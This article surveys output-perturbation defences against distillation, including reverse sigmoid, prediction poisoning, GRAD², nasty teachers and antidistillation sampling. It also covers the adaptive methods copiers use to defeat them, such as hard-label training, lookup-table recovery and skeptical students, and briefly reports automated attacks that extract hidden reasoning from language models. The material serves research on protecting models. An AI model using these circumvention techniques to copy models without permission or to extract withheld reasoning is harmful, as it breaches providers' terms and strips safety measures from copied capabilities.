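# Perturbing a model's outputs so that they train imitators poorly

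## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, and what it means to spoil them

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to obtain a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. But anyone who can send a model enough questions can also train a student on its answers, without the teacher's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or training data. Output perturbation is a group of defences against such copying. The teacher's owner deliberately changes the model's outputs, whether a classifier's probabilities or a language model's text, so that they remain useful to users but make poor training data.

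According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), the technique goes back to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the combined predictions of a large ensemble of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its present name and form.

### Why soft labels teach more than the top class

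A classifier first computes raw scores, one per class, called logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 0 for three classes borrowed from an example by Hinton and colleagues. The rounded probabilities are as follows.

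| Class | Logit | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

A hard label gives only the top class, such as "BMW" for a photograph of a car, while a soft label gives the probabilities of all the classes. The soft label therefore also shows that this BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot. A good classifier encodes many such similarities, and they reflect how it will treat images outside its training data.

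At temperature 1, much of that information is in probabilities too small to affect training much. Hinton and colleagues describe two handwritten 2s. The teacher gives the first a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives the second the reverse. The difference shows which 2 looks like a 3, but it barely changes the usual training loss, the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q. They therefore raise the temperature T for both models during training and return the student to T = 1 afterwards. In the table, the higher temperature raises the carrot's probability from 0.02 to 0.19 without changing the order of the classes.

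The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, and both models' logits average zero, the gradient is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N the number of classes. Training therefore pulls every student logit towards the teacher's, including the logits of classes that neither model would ever rank first. Because of the 1/T², trainers multiply the soft-label loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on the true labels. A copier does not need to control the teacher's temperature. Anyone who has the full probabilities at T = 1 can recompute them at T = 4, because the logarithm of a probability equals the logit up to a constant, which the softmax ignores. For example, ln(0.867/0.117) is 2, the gap between the first two logits in the table.

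Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels as well, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They had trained the large network on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and the student acquired some of its tolerance to shifts although the student's own training images contained none. They also tried removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised one parameter, its bias towards the class 3. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

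The owner of a classifier can therefore alter the probabilities without changing the top class. Swapping the 0.12 and the 0.02 in the table leaves BMW on top, so a user who reads only the top class loses nothing, while a student learns that the car looks more like a carrot than like a truck. The swap does harm users who rely on the probabilities themselves. Such a defence can remove the extra information in soft labels, but as long as the top class stays correct, the student's trainer can discard the probabilities and train on correct hard labels.

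### Distillation on text

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token, and the model continues from there. A chat service typically returns the drawn tokens but not the probabilities. So Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another.

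Each token the teacher returns serves as a hard label for the text before it. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to lower −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), a penalty that is large when the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability. Over many draws from the same starting text, the average penalty approaches the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution, so enough samples would convey that distribution, which is the soft label. In practice, a long passage rarely occurs twice, so the student gets only one sample per position. Longer answers partly make up for this, since an answer of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand training positions.

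Temperature has a different role here, where the provider applies it when drawing tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. As the temperature rises, it draws unlikely tokens more often and the text contains more mistakes.

Length matters most with reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that recent language models write before a final answer. Conference slides for *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) use a school problem about a garden of 72 square metres whose length is three metres more than twice its width. The final answer is two lengths. The trace names the width w, writes the length as 2w + 3, forms the equation 2w² + 3w − 72 = 0 and solves it. A student trained on the answer has to find its own way to solve the problem, whereas one trained on the trace gets a target at every step of a working solution. For the same reason, OpenAI's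 *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes traces as especially valuable training data.

The evidence on how much a teacher's exact traces help a student is mixed. OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One received the exact traces, and the other received what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with software tools. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after a first round of training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation that OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less computation. OpenAI still concluded that protecting traces may limit the transfer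 of offensive cyber skills, but the result only partly supports that conclusion, and the company has an interest in it.

### Why owners want to prevent it

Distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation from closed commercial models as a long-standing grey area. The dispute concerns competitors who do it without permission. In the same statement, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.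 Toner described the conduct reported by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a breach of their terms of service.

The companies cite safety as well as commercial motives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that someone who copies a model can reproduce its core capabilities without its safety measures. Kolter gave both motives in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a talk on his work with Savani and Trockman. He saw value in closed models staying ahead of open ones for a period, so that people can learn what the new capabilities are before anyone can clone them.

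### Two aims and how researchers measure them

Savani and colleagues state two requirements that apply, with small changes of wording, to every defence of this kind. The first, non-distillability, is that students trained on the altered outputs should do worse on a chosen task than students trained on the teacher's normal outputs. The second, nominal utility, is that the altered outputs should remain probable under the teacher's normal way of generating text. It is easy to meet just one of these, since random characters would satisfy the first and unaltered text would satisfy the second.

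Experiments report a curve that plots the teacher's accuracy against the student's. The researchers choose a perturbation strength, often written λ, and have the teacher answer a set of training questions at that setting. They train a fresh student on the answers, then score both models on test questions, which gives one point on the curve. They repeat this at other strengths to get the rest. A good defence sharply lowers the student's accuracy while barely changing the teacher's. The owner does not know which student a copier will train, so some defences compute their alterations against a proxy student that the owner controls. A fair experiment then tests the defence on a different student model.

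The curve means little without two comparisons. One is the undistilled baseline, the student's score before any training on the teacher's outputs. A student trained on altered outputs can score far below one trained on normal outputs and still improve substantially on its baseline. Only a student at or below the baseline has gained nothing on that test. Savani and colleagues found that students scored very low before distillation, so they put worked examples in the prompt to show the expected answer format. Without these examples, a student could appear to gain from distillation merely by learning where to write its answer.

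The other comparison is with raising the sampling temperature. Any method that damages the teacher's text enough will eventually damage the student, so a defence should be judged by how much more it harms the student than crude noise does for the same loss in teacher quality. Noise is a weak defence. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Savani and colleagues had a teacher with 72% accuracy and a student that reached 52% after distillation. Raising the temperature until the teacher had lost about 4% left the student's score largely unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy had to drop to 20% before its students fell below the undistilled baseline. Their own method, antidistillation sampling, which steers the choice of each token against a proxy student, reached that point with the teacher still at 70%.

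Accuracy is a narrow measure of usefulness, though, because it depends only on the final answer and not on the text a person has to read before it. Kolter showed traces produced with the teacher at about 80% accuracy and found them mostly reasonable, except that codes from XML-RPC, a protocol for calls between computers, appeared in a problem about middle-school pupils' pocket money.

The kind of student matters as much as the axes. Most of these experiments begin with a passive student, which the researchers train once on everything they have collected. Savani and colleagues tuned the training settings to get the largest gains from distillation, but they did not filter the traces. An adaptive student's trainer reacts to the defence, for instance by discarding odd-looking answers, giving more weight to trustworthy ones, cleaning the text or adding training from another source. Kolter said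 in his talk that he was sure people could get around the method by filtering the samples. Real copiers may already work in this way. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI alleged that Chinese developers had moved on to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and reinforcement-style training. If OpenAI is right, a result against a passive student gives an upper estimate of the protection an owner would get in practice.

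### Altering the reasoning or hiding it

A watermark, by contrast, leaves a statistical trace in the text that lets the owner later detect that a student trained on it, but it is not meant to stop the student from learning. The real alternative to perturbation is to withhold the valuable part of the output, and the large providers have chosen to do this. Techzine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer fully disclose their models' reasoning steps.

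Advocates of perturbation count hidden reasoning among the harms of distillation, because honest users lose access to it along with copiers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* gives two reasons against hiding it. Users rely on these models to solve problems and even to make decisions, and they have less information when the reasoning is hidden. Attackers can also break the defence and extract the reasoning anyway. Advocates argue that with perturbation, a provider could show the reasoning and still deny copiers most of its value.

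The second reason is now weaker. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier exchange in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from the company's own attacks, but they suggest that hidden reasoning can be made much harder to recover.

The first reason still holds, but what the user reads depends on when the owner perturbs the trace. If the owner perturbs the choice of tokens during generation, the model continues from the altered tokens, so the user still sees the text that led to the answer, including any odd passages. If the owner rewrites the trace afterwards, the user reads text that the model did not use. That text may explain the answer well, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached it, and such evidence is much of what a user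 wants when checking a decision.

OpenAI's comparison of the two students is relevant to both hiding the trace and perturbing it. If a student trained on answers and summaries can match or beat one trained on exact traces under some conditions, then hiding the trace hurts users more than it hinders a determined copier. Perturbing only the trace has the same weakness. For fuller protection, an owner would also have to alter the final answers, where users tolerate changes least.

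## Altering a classifier's probabilities at query time

Researchers developed the first of these defences between about 2018 and 2022, for image classifiers that companies sold as online services. A customer sends a picture and receives a probability for each class. The defences leave the teacher's weights as they are and alter the probabilities just before the service returns them, so an owner can add one to a finished model. (Retraining the teacher so that its own probabilities mislead is a separate approach.)

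Most of this work measures the alteration by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 2, and reaches 2 when all the probability has moved to classes that previously had none.

### The reverse sigmoid

Soft labels save a copier a great deal of effort. In experiments on MNIST by Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, a student trained on soft labels agreed with its teacher on 97% of test images after 300 queries. A student trained on the top class alone reached only 96% after 19,200. Lee and colleagues wanted to remove this saving without changing the top class. Their defence replaces each probability yⱼ with

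ŷⱼ = α · [yⱼ − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)]

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. β sets the size of the change, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, the formula lowers probabilities above ½ and raises those below it. It can also turn different probabilities into the same value. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, 0.001 and 0.244 both become 0.300 before rescaling. A copier who sees the result cannot tell which of the two it came from, and with K classes there can be up to 2ᴷ possible combinations of original probabilities.

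The defence worked well against a passive student with 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, while the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 82% to 40%. The student's accuracy was 36%. On MNIST, the teacher's accuracy stayed at 99% and the student's reached 68%. But the defence changed each MNIST probability by 0.17 on average, or about 1.7 in total across the ten classes, out of a possible 2. Customers therefore still got the top class but almost none of the other information in the probabilities.

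### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, put a limit on the total change and looked for the alteration within that limit that most disrupts training. For an image x with soft label y, each training step moves the student's weights w in the direction

u = Σₖ yₖ ∇w log F(x; w)ₖ = Gᵀy

F(x; w)ₖ is the student's probability for class k. Row k of the matrix G is the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of class k fastest. The label determines how much weight each of these directions gets in the training update. If the service returns an altered label ỹ, the student moves along Gᵀỹ instead.

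The defence, MAD (for "maximizing angular deviation"), chooses ỹ to maximise

‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

This expression equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they coincide and 4 when they are opposite. The altered label must still be a valid set of probabilities, and its distance from y must not exceed ε, the perturbation strength here. A variant, MAD-argmax, also requires the top class to stay the same.

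A modest change to the released probabilities can sharply turn the gradient that trains the student. The gradient on the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the label. Suppose the student gives three classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the honest label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The gradient is (−0.1, 0, 0.1), and because training moves against it, the first logit rises and the third falls. If the service instead releases (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the gradient becomes (0.1, −0.05, −0.05), and training lowers the first logit and raises the other two. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.015/(0.141 × 0.122), or about −0.87, which corresponds to a turn of about 150 degrees. The total change in the label is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.4, and the first class still has the highest probability.

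The angle depends heavily on what the student has already learned. If the student gave each class a probability of one third, the same released label would turn the gradient by only about 17 degrees, because training on either the original or the released label would still raise the first class's probability and lower the third's. An alteration of this size has the most effect on a student that already nearly matches the teacher.

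The angles that Orekondy and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were mostly small, even when they computed the alterations from the student's actual weights. The average was 15.9 degrees at ε = 0.5 and 24.9 degrees at ε = 1, and at these settings the student still learned, but more slowly. The average exceeded 90 degrees only at ε = 2, which is effectively no limit. There it reached 114.7 degrees, and the student's loss on test images rose during training.

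In practice, the owner computes G from a proxy student. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from one with fixed random weights, and they suggest that a model with a high loss gives more useful gradients. Ordinary gradient search for ỹ often stopped at poor solutions, so they used a shortcut:

1. Take each label that gives one class a probability of 1, and find the one that turns the gradient furthest. Call it y*.
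2. Release (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the limit allows.

MAD-argmax does the same but considers only labels that keep the original top class. The first step needs a backward pass through the proxy for every class. On Caltech256, which has 256 kinds of object, the average response time rose from 5 to 816 milliseconds.

The defence, MAD, was tested on six teachers, with accuracies from 72.2% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) to 99.4% on MNIST. The most effective copying method trained a student on the teacher's answers to 50,000 pictures from a different dataset, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 teacher. On MNIST, MAD reduced the student's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the teacher lost less than one percentage point. On CUB200, which has 200 species of bird, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher lost two points.

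To bring the MNIST student below 80% accuracy, MAD had to change the probabilities by a total of 0.95, compared with about 1.5 for earlier defences such as the reverse sigmoid or random noise. A change of 0.95 is still large, since it moves nearly half the probability to other classes.

### Choosing the direction

MAD can only push a student away from the direction in which the unaltered probabilities would train it. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, let the owner choose any direction z in the student's weight space. Their method, gradient redirection, chooses the label ỹ that maximises the inner product ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ under the same kind of limit. This product equals ỹ · (Gz), where Gz lists how far each unit of probability on each class pushes the student along z. Mazeika and colleagues proved that the best label within the limit comes from moving up to ε/2 of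 probability from the classes with the lowest values in Gz to the class with the highest.

In the example above, let z be the reverse of the honest step on the logits, so that its highest entry is for the third class and its lowest is for the first. With the same limit of 0.4, the rule moves 0.2 of probability from the first class to the third and releases (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The gradient is now (0.1, 0, −0.1), a turn of exactly 180 degrees. The first class remains the most probable only because the limit is small. With a limit of 0.7, the rule would release (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), and the customer would get a wrong answer.

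The method also takes less computation than MAD. Software can compute the whole list Gz by differentiating through the proxy's training gradient, which takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. On the same hardware, altering a CUB200 label took an average of 0.42 seconds, compared with 2.66 seconds for MAD.

If each label pushes the student against its own honest gradient, the pushes from different pictures can cancel out. The full defence, GRAD², avoids this by using one direction for every picture, an equal increase in all the student's weights. The direction is arbitrary, but the pushes add up, and this version did better than pushing against each honest gradient. Mazeika and colleagues also chose the direction z so that the student would give a chosen label to one secret picture. This could serve as a watermark, but they showed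 it only with access to the student's weights. Antidistillation sampling later applied the same gradient idea to a language model's tokens.

Their findings on proxies contradict those of Orekondy and colleagues. Proxies with random weights worked poorly, and the best ones had trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the copier's own queries. Alterations computed from such a proxy also worked on a student with a different architecture. But in the experiment, the owner had all the copier's queries before answering any of them. The owner of a real service has to answer queries as they arrive, and often cannot tell which come from a copier.

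The table gives accuracies in percent for students that queried the teacher with pictures from related classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no defence | 94.0 | 75.0 | 81.4 |
| Student, no defence | 91.0 | 64.5 | 59.7 |
| Student, GRAD², total change 0.1 | 90.5 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| Student, GRAD², total change 0.5 | 84.5 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| Student, GRAD², teacher loses 1 point | 83.6 | 56.6 | 45.9 |
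| Student, MAD, teacher loses 1 point | 87.4 | 57.0 | 50.4 |

A change of 0.1, small enough for most customers to ignore, hardly affects the student. At the larger settings, GRAD² lowers the student's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, which makes the copy noticeably worse but still useful. GRAD² clearly outperforms MAD on CIFAR-10 and CUB200, but barely does on CIFAR-100.

### Training on the top class alone

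If a defence preserves the top class, the copier can train on hard labels, which give only that class. Lee and colleagues accepted this and aimed only to leave the copier no better option. On CIFAR-10, they tried to get around the reverse sigmoid by building the same formula into the student, by changing the loss function, and by training a small network to undo the alteration. None of these students agreed with the teacher on more than 22% of test images, whereas a student trained on hard labels agreed on 78%. That student needed 19,200 queries, four times as many as one trained on unaltered probabilities. At the prices Lee and colleagues quoted for commercial services, $1 to $10 per thousand queries, the extra 14,400 would have cost between about $14 and $144.

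Orekondy and colleagues found the same weakness in their own variant. Students trained on the top class recovered up to their full undefended accuracy against both MAD-argmax and the reverse sigmoid. Ordinary MAD kept the CIFAR-10 student nine points below its undefended score because it sometimes changes the top class, which makes some of the copier's hard labels wrong. An owner can therefore hinder this student only by giving honest customers some wrong answers too.

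How much a copier loses by discarding the probabilities depends on the task. Without any defence, the CIFAR-10 student lost 0.2 points. The student trained on CUB200, which covers 200 bird species, lost as much as 23.4 points, presumably because similar species share so much that the small probabilities carry a lot of information. MAD lowered the CUB200 student's score by about the same amount, 23.2 points. An owner could therefore have had similar protection by returning only the name of the bird, although MAD had the advantage of still giving customers some usable probabilities.

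Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² in the same way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Students that used only the top class began with a higher error but lost less accuracy as the alterations grew. These students did worse in most settings, which the researchers take as evidence that the defence is robust. But a copier can train both kinds of student and keep the better one.

### Recovering the original probabilities

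Other adaptive students try to undo the alteration before training. If the defence adds random noise, the student can send the same picture many times and average the answers, as *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out. Averaging does not work on MAD with a fixed proxy, which returns the same altered label every time. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes averaging the answers for slightly changed copies of a picture instead.

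*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents a more elaborate method, in which the copier first trains classifiers to recognise the owner's defence, then trains a generative model to turn altered probabilities back into clean ones.

Tang and colleagues assume that the copier can run the defence on any label. The copier makes a large table of possible original labels and what the defence turns each one into. For every label the service returns, the copier looks up all the originals that lead to nearly the same result and trains the student on their average, which is the best possible guess under squared error.

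This method assumes that the copier can run MAD exactly, which would require the owner's proxy student, and the owner could keep that secret. Tang and colleagues also keep the table manageable by drawing the candidates from near the true original label, which a real copier would not know. Results with this method are therefore closer to a worst case for the owner than to a typical attack.

*QUEEN* (2024), which proposes another defence, compares these students on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 queries. The teacher's accuracy was 92.7% without a defence, and neither the reverse sigmoid nor MAD, at a limit of 1, reduced it. The table gives the students' accuracies in percent.

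| Defence | Passive student | Top class only | Recovery by lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 85.3 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| MAD | 84.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| QUEEN | 10.0 | 81.2 | 84.2 |

MAD lowered the passive student's accuracy by less than three points in this test, far less than in the MNIST and CUB200 experiments by Orekondy and colleagues. The lookup table recovered almost all of that loss. The other methods did worse. Against MAD, the original version of D-DAE left the student at 84.4%, no better than using the altered labels directly, and averaging over altered copies of each picture reduced it to 61.2%. The evidence that a copier can recover the probabilities behind MAD therefore comes mainly from the lookup table, the method with the most generous assumptions.

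QUEEN's results show most clearly how much a defence's effect depends on the student. For queries it classifies as sensitive, the defence's target label is 2q − p, where p is the honest label and q is the average output of several proxy students. In the three-class example this again gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the label that exactly reverses the gradient. The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2.7 points. It held the passive student to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, but a student that used only the top class still reached 81.2%.

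## Nasty teachers: classifiers trained to resist distillation

An owner can also build the misleading probabilities into the classifier itself. In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained image classifiers to keep most of their accuracy while producing soft labels that harmed students trained on them. They called such a classifier a nasty teacher. This adds work during training but none when answering queries, whereas MAD had to compute a new alteration for every picture. The protection also remains when customers run the model on their own machines, because there is no separate step for a copier to switch off.

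### The loss

The owner first trains an ordinary classifier and freezes it, then trains another network of the same architecture to minimise, over the training pictures,

L = −ln p(y) − ω · T² · KL(pᵀ ‖ rᵀ)

Here p(y) is the probability that the new network gives to the true class y at temperature 1, and pᵀ and rᵀ are the soft labels of the new and frozen networks at a raised temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). It is zero when the two soft labels agree, and large when the new network gives high probability to classes that have low probability under the frozen one.

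The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the true labels, which keeps the new network accurate. The second is subtracted, so disagreement with the frozen copy lowers the loss. Its weight ω is the perturbation strength. The factor T² offsets how much gradients shrink at high temperatures, as in ordinary distillation. Ma and colleagues used ω = 0.004 and T = 4 for CIFAR-10, ω = 0.005 and T = 20 for CIFAR-100, and ω = 0.01 and T = 20 for Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

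The two terms are compatible because they use different temperatures. Suppose the normal classifier gives a picture of a BMW the logits 12, 8 and 0, and the nasty one gives it 12, 0 and 8.

| Class | Normal logit | Nasty logit | Normal, T = 1 | Nasty, T = 1 | Normal, T = 4 | Nasty, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 12 | 12 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
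| Carrot | 0 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.259 |

The cross-entropy is 0.018 for both networks because it depends only on the BMW's probability at temperature 1. The divergence at T = 4 is 0.449, so with ω = 0.004 the swap lowers the loss by 0.004 × 16 × 0.449, or about 0.029, without reducing accuracy. A customer still sees a BMW with 98% confidence, but a student trained at T = 4 learns that the car is about seven times as likely to be a carrot as a garbage truck.

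The weight ω determines how far this goes. If the nasty network raised the carrot's logit from 8 to 11, the divergence would grow by another 0.41, but the BMW's probability at temperature 1 would fall to 0.73 and the cross-entropy would rise by 0.30. At ω = 0.004, the extra divergence would reduce the loss by only 0.026, so training would not make that change, but at ω = 0.1 it would reduce the loss by 0.66, which is enough to outweigh the rise in cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off on real pictures, where a larger ω harmed students more and lowered the teacher's accuracy further.

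Ma and colleagues' nasty classifiers typically gave several classes high scores at the raised temperature, whereas a normal classifier gave only one class a high score. The features computed before the last layer still separated the classes much as in a normal network, so they conclude that the training mainly changed the last layer. Anyone who obtained the weights might therefore get around the defence by replacing that layer.

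### How much the students lost

In the main experiments, the student's trainer had all of the teacher's labelled training pictures. The student's loss weighted the teacher's soft labels at 0.9 and the true labels at 0.1. For the undistilled baseline, Ma and colleagues trained the same student on the true labels alone. ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are small networks, and the ResNets are larger. The table gives accuracies in percent.

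| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, normal → nasty | Student | Undistilled baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1 → 94.6 | Plain five-layer network | 86.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| | | ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.4 → 77.4 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 3.5 |
| | | ResNet-18 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
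| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 58.7 → 57.8 | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 23.2 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 1.8 |
| | | ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 44.7 |

Across all the teachers tested, every student of a nasty teacher scored between 1.7 and 67.6 percentage points lower in accuracy than the same student trained without a teacher. According to the paper's introduction, the nasty teachers themselves lose less than one point of accuracy, but the results include larger drops, up to 2.6 points for a ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet.

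The teacher's owner does not choose the student's temperature or the weight on its soft labels, so Ma and colleagues varied both. The nasty teacher harmed the student at every temperature from 1 to 20, generally more at higher ones. Putting less weight on the soft labels helped the student, but it also reduced what a student could gain from a normal teacher.

Ma and colleagues also tested copiers without the training data, who generate artificial pictures and train a student on the teacher's answers to them. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 92.5% with a normal teacher and 86.2% with a nasty one. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 71.1% and 65.7%. They count these drops of five to six points as a success. But guessing would give 10% and 1%, so the student still learned most of what it could from the nasty teacher, and a copier with no labels has no other way to train one.

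### What later students recovered

Later in 2021, Kundu, Sun and colleagues showed in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* that a student can limit the damage by learning from the teacher's soft labels only at an extra output partway through the network, and from the true labels at the final output. This "skeptical" student also uses its final output to train another intermediate one. On CIFAR-100, the method raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 from 7.1% to 66.6%. This was still below the student's baseline of 69.2%, so it had avoided most of the harm but learned nothing useful from the teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student beat its baseline, with 65.8% against 63.1%, though some of that gain may come from the student training on its own final output.

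Kundu and colleagues also found that the harm can pass to a student's own students, so a second round of ordinary distillation does not remove the defence. A ResNet-18 trained by a nasty ResNet-50 scored 72.5%, and a second ResNet-18 trained by the first scored 71.0%, against a baseline of 77.6%.

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, set out to recover the information that a nasty teacher obscures. They proposed two methods:

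- High-temperature composition recovers the differences among the wrong classes with low scores, which a few inflated wrong classes otherwise drown out. It also restores the correct class to its leading position.
- A sequence of contrastive models recovers the similarities between classes that persist across several distorted versions of the teacher. The average of these versions resembles the normal teacher more closely than the nasty one does. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the divergence from the normal teacher fell from 14.6 to 5.8.

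The table shows four of their thirteen combinations of dataset, teacher and student, in percent.

| Dataset, teacher and student | Undistilled baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high-temperature composition | Nasty, contrastive sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 31.7 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
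| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 3.0 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 56.3 | 61.0 |

Jandial and colleagues report an improvement of up to 68.63%, which is the gap in percentage points between 3.03% and 71.66% in the third row. Nearly all of it comes from restoring a student whose accuracy had collapsed; compared with training without a teacher, the student gained 2.8 points. More importantly, both methods beat the undistilled baseline in all thirteen combinations, and the contrastive sequence matched or beat ordinary distillation from a normal teacher in six.

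Two features of the experiments favor these methods. Jandial and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own students but used fixed settings for ordinary distillation. The contrastive sequence also requires the copier to train several more networks on the true labels. An average of several networks tends to be a good teacher, so some of the gain may not come from the nasty teacher. Their test without true labels avoids this second problem. In that test, high-temperature composition raised a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 74.2%, about what the same student reached with a normal teacher and true labels.

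The sharp drops in student accuracy also depend on how the copier trains the student. On CIFAR-10, with the same ω for the teacher, an ordinary MobileNetV2 student reached 88.1% accuracy in Kundu and colleagues' experiments and 31.7% in Jandial and colleagues'. The first group trained it at temperature 4 and the second at 20, among other differences. A copier whose student collapsed could try another temperature.

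In the same paper, Jandial and colleagues turn the contrastive method into a stronger defence. The owner trains a classifier to diverge from an existing nasty teacher, which gives it more false peaks, repeats the step if necessary, and releases one of the resulting classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 63.2% accuracy with the original nasty ResNet-50 as its teacher and 54.0% with the new one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.7% and 73.2%. The new teachers were 1.3 to 2 points less accurate than the nasty ones and 2.1 to 2.5 points less accurate than normal ones. To check that this lower accuracy did not explain the stronger protection, they stopped training a nasty teacher early, at about the same accuracy, and found that it mostly protected much less well. But they report the new defence's results only against ordinary distillation, not against their own improved methods.

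### Releasing only a few logits

In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that nasty soft labels, which still put the right class first, do so much harm because they are sparse, with a few classes sharing nearly all the probability. Their "stingy teacher" makes labels sparse without retraining by keeping the N highest logits of a normal classifier and setting the rest to minus infinity.

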